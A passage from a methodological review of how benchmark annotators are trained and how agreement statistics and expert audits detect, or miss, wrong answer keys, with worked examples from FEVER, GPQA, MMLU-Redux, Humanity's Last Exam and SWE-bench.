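| Read two expert solutions | 61% | $0.20 | 52% |

Reading two worked solutions was the least demanding form of training and had the best result. Drop-out can't easily explain its 13-point advantage over no training, because almost the same share of people stayed in both groups. The groups that had to solve the training questions lost far more people. Those who remained were probably more determined, so their accuracy may overstate how well the training worked.

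Attempting a question and then seeing the expert's solution was barely better than no training, which is surprising because many projects use their seed sets this way. However, the workers didn't have to read the solution and received no extra pay for doing so. An annotation project that requires trainees to discuss their mistakes might well do better.

Reading the expert solutions may also have increased workers' effort as much as it improved their method. The solutions were more thorough than the answers Doroudi and colleagues expected from workers, and workers who had read them spent longer on each new question (9.6 minutes, against 8.3 without training) and wrote more about their steps. The extra effort would still help a benchmark, because careful readers find more errors.

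A second experiment addressed the shortage of experts. Workers learned even more from checking other workers' solutions than from reading expert ones, provided that the researchers showed them only solutions above a certain length. The researchers used length as a crude measure of quality that required no expert judgement. A project could try the same with its junior annotators' most detailed explanations, though it would need to make sure the explanations were correct.

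#### Control items that show the answer

Control items are usually hidden so that annotators treat them like any other work. Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues (2021), in *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, studied visible ones, which show workers the correct answer after they submit their own. Workers drew boxes around every face in 140 photographs, each containing 1 to 14 faces. Accuracy was the average overlap between the workers' boxes and the correct ones, with a missed face counted as zero.

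| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No feedback | 73.7 |
| Visible control items at the start only | 75.5 |
| Visible control items throughout | 75.5 |
| Many at the start, fewer later | 75.7 |
| The same, with a running score, bonuses and blocking | 79.3 |

Feedback alone added only about 2 points, but the other methods did worse. Hettiachchi and colleagues also tried paying more for crowded photographs, splitting them into smaller jobs, and having workers improve one another's boxes, and none of these beat the baseline. Accuracy declined as people did more work if the control items came only at the start, but held steady if the control items continued. This agrees with Bayerl and Paul's advice to keep retraining annotators.

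The last row of the table combines several changes. Workers could see their current accuracy and the bonus level it earned, and anyone who failed a control item immediately got another. The system blocked workers who failed three in a row and whose overall accuracy was too low. The extra 3.6 points could therefore come from motivation or from removing weak workers, without any additional learning. In all the groups with visible control items, many people also left after a few photographs, which Hettiachchi and colleagues welcome as a sign that the checks deterred some workers.

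In tasks about faces, workers can see the right answer at a glance. When a visible control item marks step 4 of a proof as wrong, the annotator also needs to know why, and if the expert label is mistaken, everyone who sees it will learn the mistake.

### Series of practice rounds

As evidence that training worked, benchmark and dataset papers more often report that kappa rose over successive rounds, in which annotators label a batch, discuss it and label another.

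*Shedding New Light on the Language of the Dark Web* (Jin, Jang and colleagues, 2022) describes a project that sorted 10,000 dark web pages, which people can reach only with special software, into ten topics such as drugs, gambling and hacking. Ten annotators from a company that analyses online threats labelled three practice batches of 50 pages each. After each batch, the annotators discussed their disagreements and the researchers revised the guidelines. Fleiss' kappa rose from 0.67 on the first batch to 0.72 on the second and 0.88 on the third.

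Jin and colleagues report an agreement of 0.88 for the whole corpus, but they measured it only on the last 50 practice pages. To save time, only one annotator labelled each of the remaining pages, so nobody knows whether agreement stayed that high. Training took one month of the three-month project, and the two months that followed were long enough for standards to drift.

In other series, agreement rises less steadily. A 2025 corpus labelled for psychological defences, the ways people protect themselves from distressing thoughts, had agreement of 0.50, 0.43, 0.64 and 0.67 in its practice rounds, and 0.64 in the main work. The drop in the second round shows that these values also change for reasons other than training. The figure from the main work is the most valuable of the five because it shows that agreement roughly held after practice ended.

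*SciEval* (2026) reports a steeper rise, from 0.23 to 0.72 and then 0.86. In *ReasoningShield*, the gain from discussing one batch mostly disappeared on later datasets. If the later kappas come from consensus labels, agreement on those datasets before discussion may have been lower than at the start.

### Other reasons for a rising kappa

If training teaches annotators the task, their agreement should rise over successive measurements, but several other things would produce the same rise.

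Most projects revise their guidelines between rounds, which can raise agreement without any training. If a new rule says that any step which divides by a possible zero is flawed, agreement will rise even among people who have never attended a training session. That gain is useful, but it comes from the rule. A project can test whether the training discussions also helped by giving the final guidelines to a few new annotators. If they agree with each other as well as the trained group does, the discussions added little for anyone but the people writing the guidelines.

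Each training round usually has a new batch of items, which may be easier or have a different mix of labels. Kappa can change a great deal with the mix, even if the annotators' accuracy doesn't. Small batches also add noise. If the share of annotator pairs who agree varies from page to page with a standard deviation of 0.3, and each batch has 50 pages with the ten topics as common as they are in the full dark web corpus, each kappa has a standard error of about 0.05. The rise from 0.67 to 0.72 could then easily be chance, while the rise from 0.72 to 0.88 would be harder to dismiss.

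To deal with this, a project can have a random half of its annotators label batch 1 before the training and batch 2 after it, and the other half do the reverse. Each batch is then labeled equally often before and after the training.

A team that trains annotators until kappa passes a target will tend to stop on a round where the estimate is high by chance. Suppose true kappa is 0.70 throughout, each round's estimate has a standard error of 0.08, and training ends the first time the estimate exceeds 0.75. On average, the team will need almost four rounds and the final estimate will be about 0.80, although no annotator has improved. The team can correct for this by measuring agreement once more on new items after deciding to stop, and publishing that value.

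Agreement rises when the weakest annotators leave between rounds, just as it does when an entry test screens them out, so a fair comparison across rounds uses the same annotators throughout.

Annotators who discuss their labels may learn what the most senior or most confident person tends to say. Such conformity is the most troubling possibility for a benchmark because it can raise agreement while lowering accuracy. For example, suppose two annotators each label 85% of solutions correctly, with balanced labels and independent mistakes. Their kappa is 0.49. If a discussion then gives them a shared misconception that makes both of them mislabel a tenth of the solutions, with those errors split evenly between the two labels, and nothing else changes, kappa rises to 0.54 and accuracy falls to 76.5%.

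Annotators can keep a shared misconception even when they work separately in the next round. Only a comparison with labels from outside the group can reveal it, so experiments with known answers are better evidence about training than repeated rises in kappa. A good test of training would randomly assign annotators to training or to the guidelines alone, have both groups label the same new items, and report both their agreement and their accuracy against separately produced expert labels.

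### When annotators read a model's reasoning

A language model can also influence annotators. In *ReasonScaffold* (2026), agreement rose when annotators saw a model's reasoning about the items they were labelling. The reasoning may have drawn their attention to details they had missed, but it also exposed them all to the same influence, so their labels were no longer independent in the way that kappa requires.

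Showing annotators a model's explanations could raise their kappa without making them more accurate. Suppose the same two annotators, who are each 85% accurate and have a kappa of 0.49, see explanations from a model that is also 85% accurate and whose mistakes are independent of theirs. If each annotator accepts the model's verdict on a random half of the solutions and otherwise keeps their own, both remain 85% accurate on average, but their kappa rises to 0.62. On Landis and Koch's scale, their agreement goes from "moderate" to "substantial".

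Reading someone else's argument can make people more accurate. Nangia and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment by Ryan Drapeau and others in which crowdworkers justified a label, read a justification by another worker or an expert, and then reconsidered. The workers' accuracy improved significantly. A model's explanation might have the same effect if it is usually right, or if annotators are good at spotting when it is wrong.

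Reasoning benchmarks carry an added risk because their labels will later be used to score models. If annotators adopt one model's mistakes, that model, and any others that reason like it, will get credit for wrong answers. Researchers who want to use such explanations should record each annotator's label before showing the explanations, calculate kappa from those first labels, and have an expert check a sample of the changed labels. The explanations helped if most of the changes were from wrong to right.

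## Expert validation and the errors that agreement misses

Annotators who share a mistake will agree on it, so an agreement statistic can't reveal it. *Expert validation*, in which specialists check items or labels that other people produced, can sometimes reveal it. How much the specialists find depends largely on whether they see the proposed answer first and how long they spend on each item.

### How annotators come to share a mistake

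Annotators who make careless slips usually reach different wrong answers, but those who misread a question in the same way reach the same one. Suppose a question asks how many positive whole numbers divide 36, not counting 36 itself. The answer is 8, but three annotators who miss the last phrase will all answer 9, and their agreement will make 9 look correct.

A missing fact has the same effect. If three chemists learned a rule that later measurements overturned, they will all approve an answer that depends on it. When Zhai and colleagues classified the defects in Humanity's Last Exam, one of their 19 categories covered questions that contradict accepted theory.

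Annotators can also share information that a benchmark's users lack. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) presents 185,445 claims that annotators checked against Wikipedia and labelled as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. One claim is "David Beckham was with United." The annotators knew which Wikipedia page the claim was about, so they could easily take "United" to mean Manchester United. Someone who sees only the claim might think of another football club or an airline.

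Guidelines can also produce agreement on a doubtful label. For the claim "Shakira is Canadian", annotators might find a sentence describing Shakira as a Colombian singer. Thorne and colleagues told them not to count this as a refutation, because a person can hold two citizenships. The rule is reasonable, but the opposite rule would have produced equally consistent labels.

### Bias passed on by examples

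Crowdworkers can copy unintended patterns from the examples they are given. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, studied 14 language benchmarks whose items crowdworkers had written after reading instructions with a few examples. On average, 72.7% of a benchmark's instruction examples shared one word pattern, such as opening with "How long". The same pattern appeared in 60.5% of the items workers wrote.

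Sometimes the workers used the pattern more often than the examples did. In QUOREF, a benchmark about working out who or what a phrase refers to, about 36% of the examples asked "What is the name" of someone or something, while about 59% of the workers' questions did. When Parmar and colleagues compared instructions with and without examples for QUOREF and one other benchmark, the pattern was much less common without them. This suggests that the workers weren't using the phrase only because it is a natural way to ask such questions.

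Copied patterns can inflate scores. After training on questions with and without the pattern, the smaller version of T5, a 2019 language model, averaged 56.4 on those with it and 52.4 on the rest. The larger version averaged 54.8 and 53.4. The effect varied between benchmarks and was sometimes reversed, so it is a reason to check for patterns but doesn't justify correcting every score.

These workers were writing questions, so the study is only indirect evidence about people who learn to label from a seed set. But if every flawed solution in a seed set contains an algebra slip near the end, trainees may learn to look for that pattern, and adding more examples of the same kind won't help. Parmar and colleagues recommend drawing examples from a varied pool and giving each annotator a different random selection.

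An expert's mistakes can spread in the same way. Suppose an expert calls half of the solutions sound and half flawed, but a tenth of these verdicts are wrong. Three trainees learn to reproduce the expert's verdicts 95% of the time, and their deviations are independent. They will score about 95% on control items that the expert labelled, and their kappa will be 0.81, or "almost perfect" on Landis and Koch's scale, but only 86% of their verdicts will be correct.

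A majority vote would match the expert's label on 99% of items but be correct on only 89%. A project could find the problem cheaply by asking another expert who did not help build the seed set to label it from scratch. If the second expert labels every item correctly, they will disagree with about one in ten of the original labels.

### What each kind of check can find

| Expert's task | Good at finding | Likely to miss |
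|---|---|---|
| Solve the item without seeing the key | Wrong keys and ambiguous questions | Bad reasoning behind a correct answer |
| Review the key and its reasoning | Gaps in the argument, wrong units | Other readings of the question |
| Audit a random sample | The overall error rate | Individual errors outside the sample |

#### Solving without the key

GPQA, which David Rein and colleagues published in 2023, is a set of 448 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. An expert in the relevant field answered each question before seeing the writer's answer and explanation, then gave feedback. The writer could then revise the question, and another expert repeated the process. Three skilled people from other fields also tried each question, with unrestricted web access.

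The experts chose the keyed answer 65% of the time, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes they recognised in retrospect. People from other fields chose it 34% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The questions clearly require expertise, but when an expert's answer differs from the key, it is hard to tell whether the key is wrong or the question is just difficult.

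As a rough calculation, suppose 5% of keys are wrong, and an expert answering without seeing the key independently picks the right option 65% of the time and otherwise chooses evenly among the other three. The expert will disagree with the key on about 38% of questions, but the key will be wrong in only about 12% of those cases. When the expert agrees with the key, the key will be wrong less than 1% of the time. Blind solving is therefore much better at confirming correct keys than at identifying wrong ones, so each disagreement needs a follow-up.

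If a project kept only questions on which two such experts both matched the key, it would lose about 60% of its questions, and about 0.2% of the remaining keys would be wrong. The 0.2% figure assumes that the experts' mistakes are independent of the question writer's. If they all learned the same wrong fact, both experts could match a wrong key. GPQA's widely used Diamond subset was selected with a similar filter, and contains 198 questions that experts generally answered correctly and most non-experts did not.

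#### Reviewing the key with its reasoning

Reviewing a written solution is usually faster than solving the problem, and it can reveal a faulty derivation that reaches the right answer. But a reviewer who has already read a solution may not notice that the question allows another reading. Reviewers can also miss a bad step when the argument is fluent.

*Classroom Final Exam* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with a language model that graded answers to university science and mathematics questions. Human experts first marked 305 answers as right or wrong. When the model compared each answer with only the correct final values, it accepted an average of 8.5 wrong answers and rejected 1.5 right ones. When it compared them with the full reference solution, it accepted 20.5 wrong answers and rejected 11 right ones, so the longer text seems to have increased both kinds of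 error. The experiment doesn't show that people would respond the same way, but it is a reason to be careful about how much a reviewer sees at the start.

Like annotators who are about to read a model's explanation, reviewers can avoid most of this influence by writing down their own answer first.

Thorough review takes a lot of time. Gao and colleagues employed 17 experts for a total of 945 hours to screen questions, revise them and check the reasoning. That is about two hours for each of the 449 questions in their benchmark, including the time spent on questions they rejected. The questions had also already appeared in university courses, where students had a chance to expose the worst problems.

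#### Auditing a sample

An expert audit estimates how many errors remain in a benchmark, which is often what its users most want to know. Experts can solve a sample of the items, review their answer keys, or both. As with kappa, the sample has to be random. Small audits can be falsely reassuring. If experts check 100 random items and find no errors, the true error rate could still be about 3%.

MMLU-Redux is an audit of MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects. Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues had experts recheck 100 questions per subject (5,700 in total). They estimated that 6.49% of MMLU's questions contain an error, such as a wrong answer key, an unclear question, or more than one correct option. In virology, 57% of the checked questions had errors.

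The overall error rate of 6.49% would therefore badly mislead anyone using MMLU to compare models' knowledge of virology. Sampling every subject equally revealed the problem, whereas a random sample of a few hundred questions from the whole benchmark would have included only a handful on virology.

### Three checks on FEVER

FEVER is an old dataset, but it is useful here because Thorne and colleagues checked it in three ways. Each way measured something different.

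| Check | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among five annotators | 7,506 claims | Fleiss' kappa of 0.68 |
| Comparison with experts' evidence | 1% of the data | 95% precision, 72% recall |
| Review by the dataset's authors | 227 examples | 91% correct |

The kappa measures agreement on the labels (supported, refuted or not enough information), while the comparison with experts covers the Wikipedia sentences that annotators chose as evidence. Ordinary annotators were advised to spend no more than two or three minutes on a claim, while the experts had no suggested time limit and searched all of Wikipedia for every relevant sentence. About 95% of the sentences that annotators chose were also in the experts' set (precision), but annotators found only 72% of the experts' sentences (recall).

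A label can be correct even when annotators missed some of the evidence, so low recall doesn't mean that 28% of the labels are wrong. For "Akshay Kumar is an actor", an expert added 34 sentences, most of them listing films, though one would have been enough to settle the claim. Missing sentences matter more when a program is scored on the evidence it finds, because it can lose points for a valid sentence that no annotator recorded. Thorne and colleagues recommend that people check these apparent mistakes later.

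The authors reviewed the 227 examples and found problems in about 20, but only four had the wrong label. In most of the other flawed examples, the label was right but the recorded evidence was insufficient. The rate of wrong labels was 1.8%, with a 95% interval of about 0.5% to 4.4%.

This is far fewer errors than the kappa would suggest. If three labels are equally common and annotators make independent mistakes, a kappa of 0.68 implies that each annotator gets about one label in nine wrong. The authors may have found fewer errors partly because they were judging labels and evidence already in front of them. If an annotator had missed a relevant page and chosen "not enough information", the authors would have noticed only by searching for that page themselves.

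Alternatively, many disagreements may have been over borderline claims, where a reviewer would accept either label. The experts' unlimited search could have helped decide between these explanations, but Thorne and colleagues report only how well the evidence matched, not how often the experts would have changed the label.

### Audits of Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam shows how a search for hard questions can also collect wrong answer keys. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* reports that contributors made more than 70,000 submission attempts. About 13,000 questions went to human review because leading models had failed them. Reviewers and organisers narrowed these to 6,000 candidates, then to 2,500 public questions and a private set.

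If a question's key is wrong, this filter counts a model's correct answer as a failure. If 5% of the 70,000 attempts had wrong keys and the models never gave the same wrong answers, all 3,500 would pass the filter and make up 27% of the 13,000 questions sent for review. The real share is unknown, but wrong keys must have been more common after the filter than before it, unless models tended to make the same mistakes as the contributors.

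Human reviewers with graduate degrees in their fields then had to remove them. According to *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), reviewers did not have to verify a full solution if doing so would take more than five minutes, which is very little time for a question chosen because it is hard. The limit made it possible to review thousands of submissions, but it also meant that many answer keys depended on the contributor being right.

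Later audits found many disputed answers. Phan and colleagues audited 300 questions and estimated expert disagreement at 15.4%. The rate was 18% for biology, chemistry and health, and would have been 25% if a single expert's dissent had counted as disagreement. FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for searching scientific literature, had earlier estimated that published research directly contradicts the answers to 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions.

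The estimates differ partly because they count different things. An expert can disagree with a correct key, and a published paper can be wrong. Even the lowest estimate is well above the error rate of a carefully checked benchmark. The gap between 18% and 25% comes entirely from the rule for combining reviewers' opinions.

Zhai and colleagues went further and tried to repair the benchmark. Outside experts first judged each question, answer and reference solution. Several models then attempted each question eight times, and the team compared the models' answers with the key. Internal experts weighed this evidence and approved only questions they had no serious doubts about. For questions that seemed repairable, two outside teams independently proposed corrections, and internal experts chose one or combined them.

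Eight models scored an average of 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the revised benchmark than on the original, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions whose original wording or key was wrong. This is consistent with models having lost points for correct answers, but it isn't independent proof. The checkers had seen models' answers while deciding which keys to doubt, so scores were likely to rise somewhat even if a few revisions were mistaken. Specialists who had seen neither the models' answers nor the proposed corrections could test the revisions by solving a random sample of the revised questions.

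The benchmark's makers have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, now uses it in its main index and lists the original as a legacy evaluation. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking* divides the questions into 500 on reasoning and 500 on knowledge. Scores on the two versions are not directly comparable, since a higher score on HLE-Diamond could come from more accurate answer keys, easier questions, or both.

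### Two audits of programming benchmarks

Programming benchmarks use hidden tests as the answer key. Like written answers, these tests can be wrong: they can reject a correct solution or accept a bad one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of SWE-bench Verified, the 500 tasks that remained after three developers screened each one.

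The audit covered 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem independently, and another team rechecked any flaw they reported. The reviewers found material flaws in 82 of the problems (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need, such as a function name that the task never mentioned. In 26, the tests checked for features that the description left out. The other seven had various other flaws.

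The 59.4% covers only problems that OpenAI chose because a strong model often failed them, and unfair tests are a common reason for failure. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, the rate for the full benchmark would be 16.4%. The true figure is probably higher. Models tend to pass tasks whose tests are too weak to reject bad solutions, so the audit would have missed most of these.

All three developers must have agreed, wrongly, that each of these 82 problems was acceptable, because the original screening removed any task to which even one developer gave a severe rating. If each developer had independently caught 80% of seriously flawed tasks, all three would have missed only about 1 in 125. They flagged roughly 1,040 tasks for unfair tests, so we would expect them to have missed about eight others rather than 82.

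Either each developer caught far fewer than 80% of the flaws, or the developers tended to overlook the same ones. The second explanation is plausible because a test that requires an unmentioned function name can look reasonable to anyone who has just read the official solution. The engineers in 2026 may also have applied a stricter standard.

OpenAI initially recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew that advice in July 2026 after auditing the benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final judgement. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task.

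The agents and researcher judged 200 tasks (27.4% of the public set) to be broken, while the engineers judged 249 (34.1%) to be. They differed most on tests that check too little and so let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers chose this as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

The engineers had to form their own opinion from the task, its tests and the official solution before they looked at the automated analysis. Their verdicts are therefore better evidence than if they had started from the agents' conclusions, although they knew the official solution from the beginning. They reviewed only flagged tasks, so neither percentage includes flaws that the filter missed. If 5% of the other 445 tasks were also broken, the engineers' figure would rise from 34% to 37%.

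### What wrong keys do to scores

If 4% of a benchmark's answer keys are wrong, a model that is always right will score about 96%. Weaker models lose points too, but the wrong keys explain a much smaller share of their apparent mistakes. These estimates assume that models are equally accurate on every question and never give the same wrong answer as the key.

| True accuracy | Score with 4% of keys wrong | Apparent mistakes on questions with a wrong key |
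|---|---|---|
| 50% | 48.0% | 8% |
| 80% | 76.8% | 17% |
| 90% | 86.4% | 29% |
| 98% | 94.1% | 68% |
| 100% | 96.0% | 100% |

A benchmark can therefore be accurate enough when new and become misleading as models improve, even if its labels don't change. For the model with 98% true accuracy, about two-thirds of the answers marked wrong are on questions with a wrong key. SWE-bench Verified seems to have reached this stage. If the 82 flawed problems were impossible to pass, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and the best published score when OpenAI reported its audit was 80.9%.

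Models do sometimes pass unfair tests, though, and they can do so because they saw the answer in training. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the model recalled release notes that named a setting the hidden tests required but the task didn't mention.

The top scores on SWE-Bench Pro must include passes on broken tasks. The best model passed 80.3% of the public tasks. If the engineers are right that 34.1% are broken, only 65.9% are sound, so at least 14 points of that score came from broken tasks. By the agents' lower count of broken tasks, at least 7 points did.

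Under the table's assumptions, a true gap of 2 points between two models shrinks only to 1.9. But one model may match more of the wrong answer keys than another, perhaps because it was trained on the same faulty source that the question writers used.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, 40 of them with wrong keys. On the other 960, model A gives 931 correct answers and model B gives 922. Model A answers all 40 miskeyed questions correctly and gets no credit for them. Model B gives the same wrong answer as the key on 15 and answers the other 25 correctly. Model B scores 93.7% and model A scores 93.1%, although model B's true accuracy is 94.7% and model A's is 97.1%.

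Correcting only some of the keys may not restore the models' correct order. If the project checks just the questions that model B appeared to get wrong, it will fix 25 keys and leave the 15 that favour model B. Model B will then score 96.2% and model A 95.6%. To find the other 15, experts need to check the questions that any model appeared to get wrong, along with a random sample of those that every model appeared to get right.
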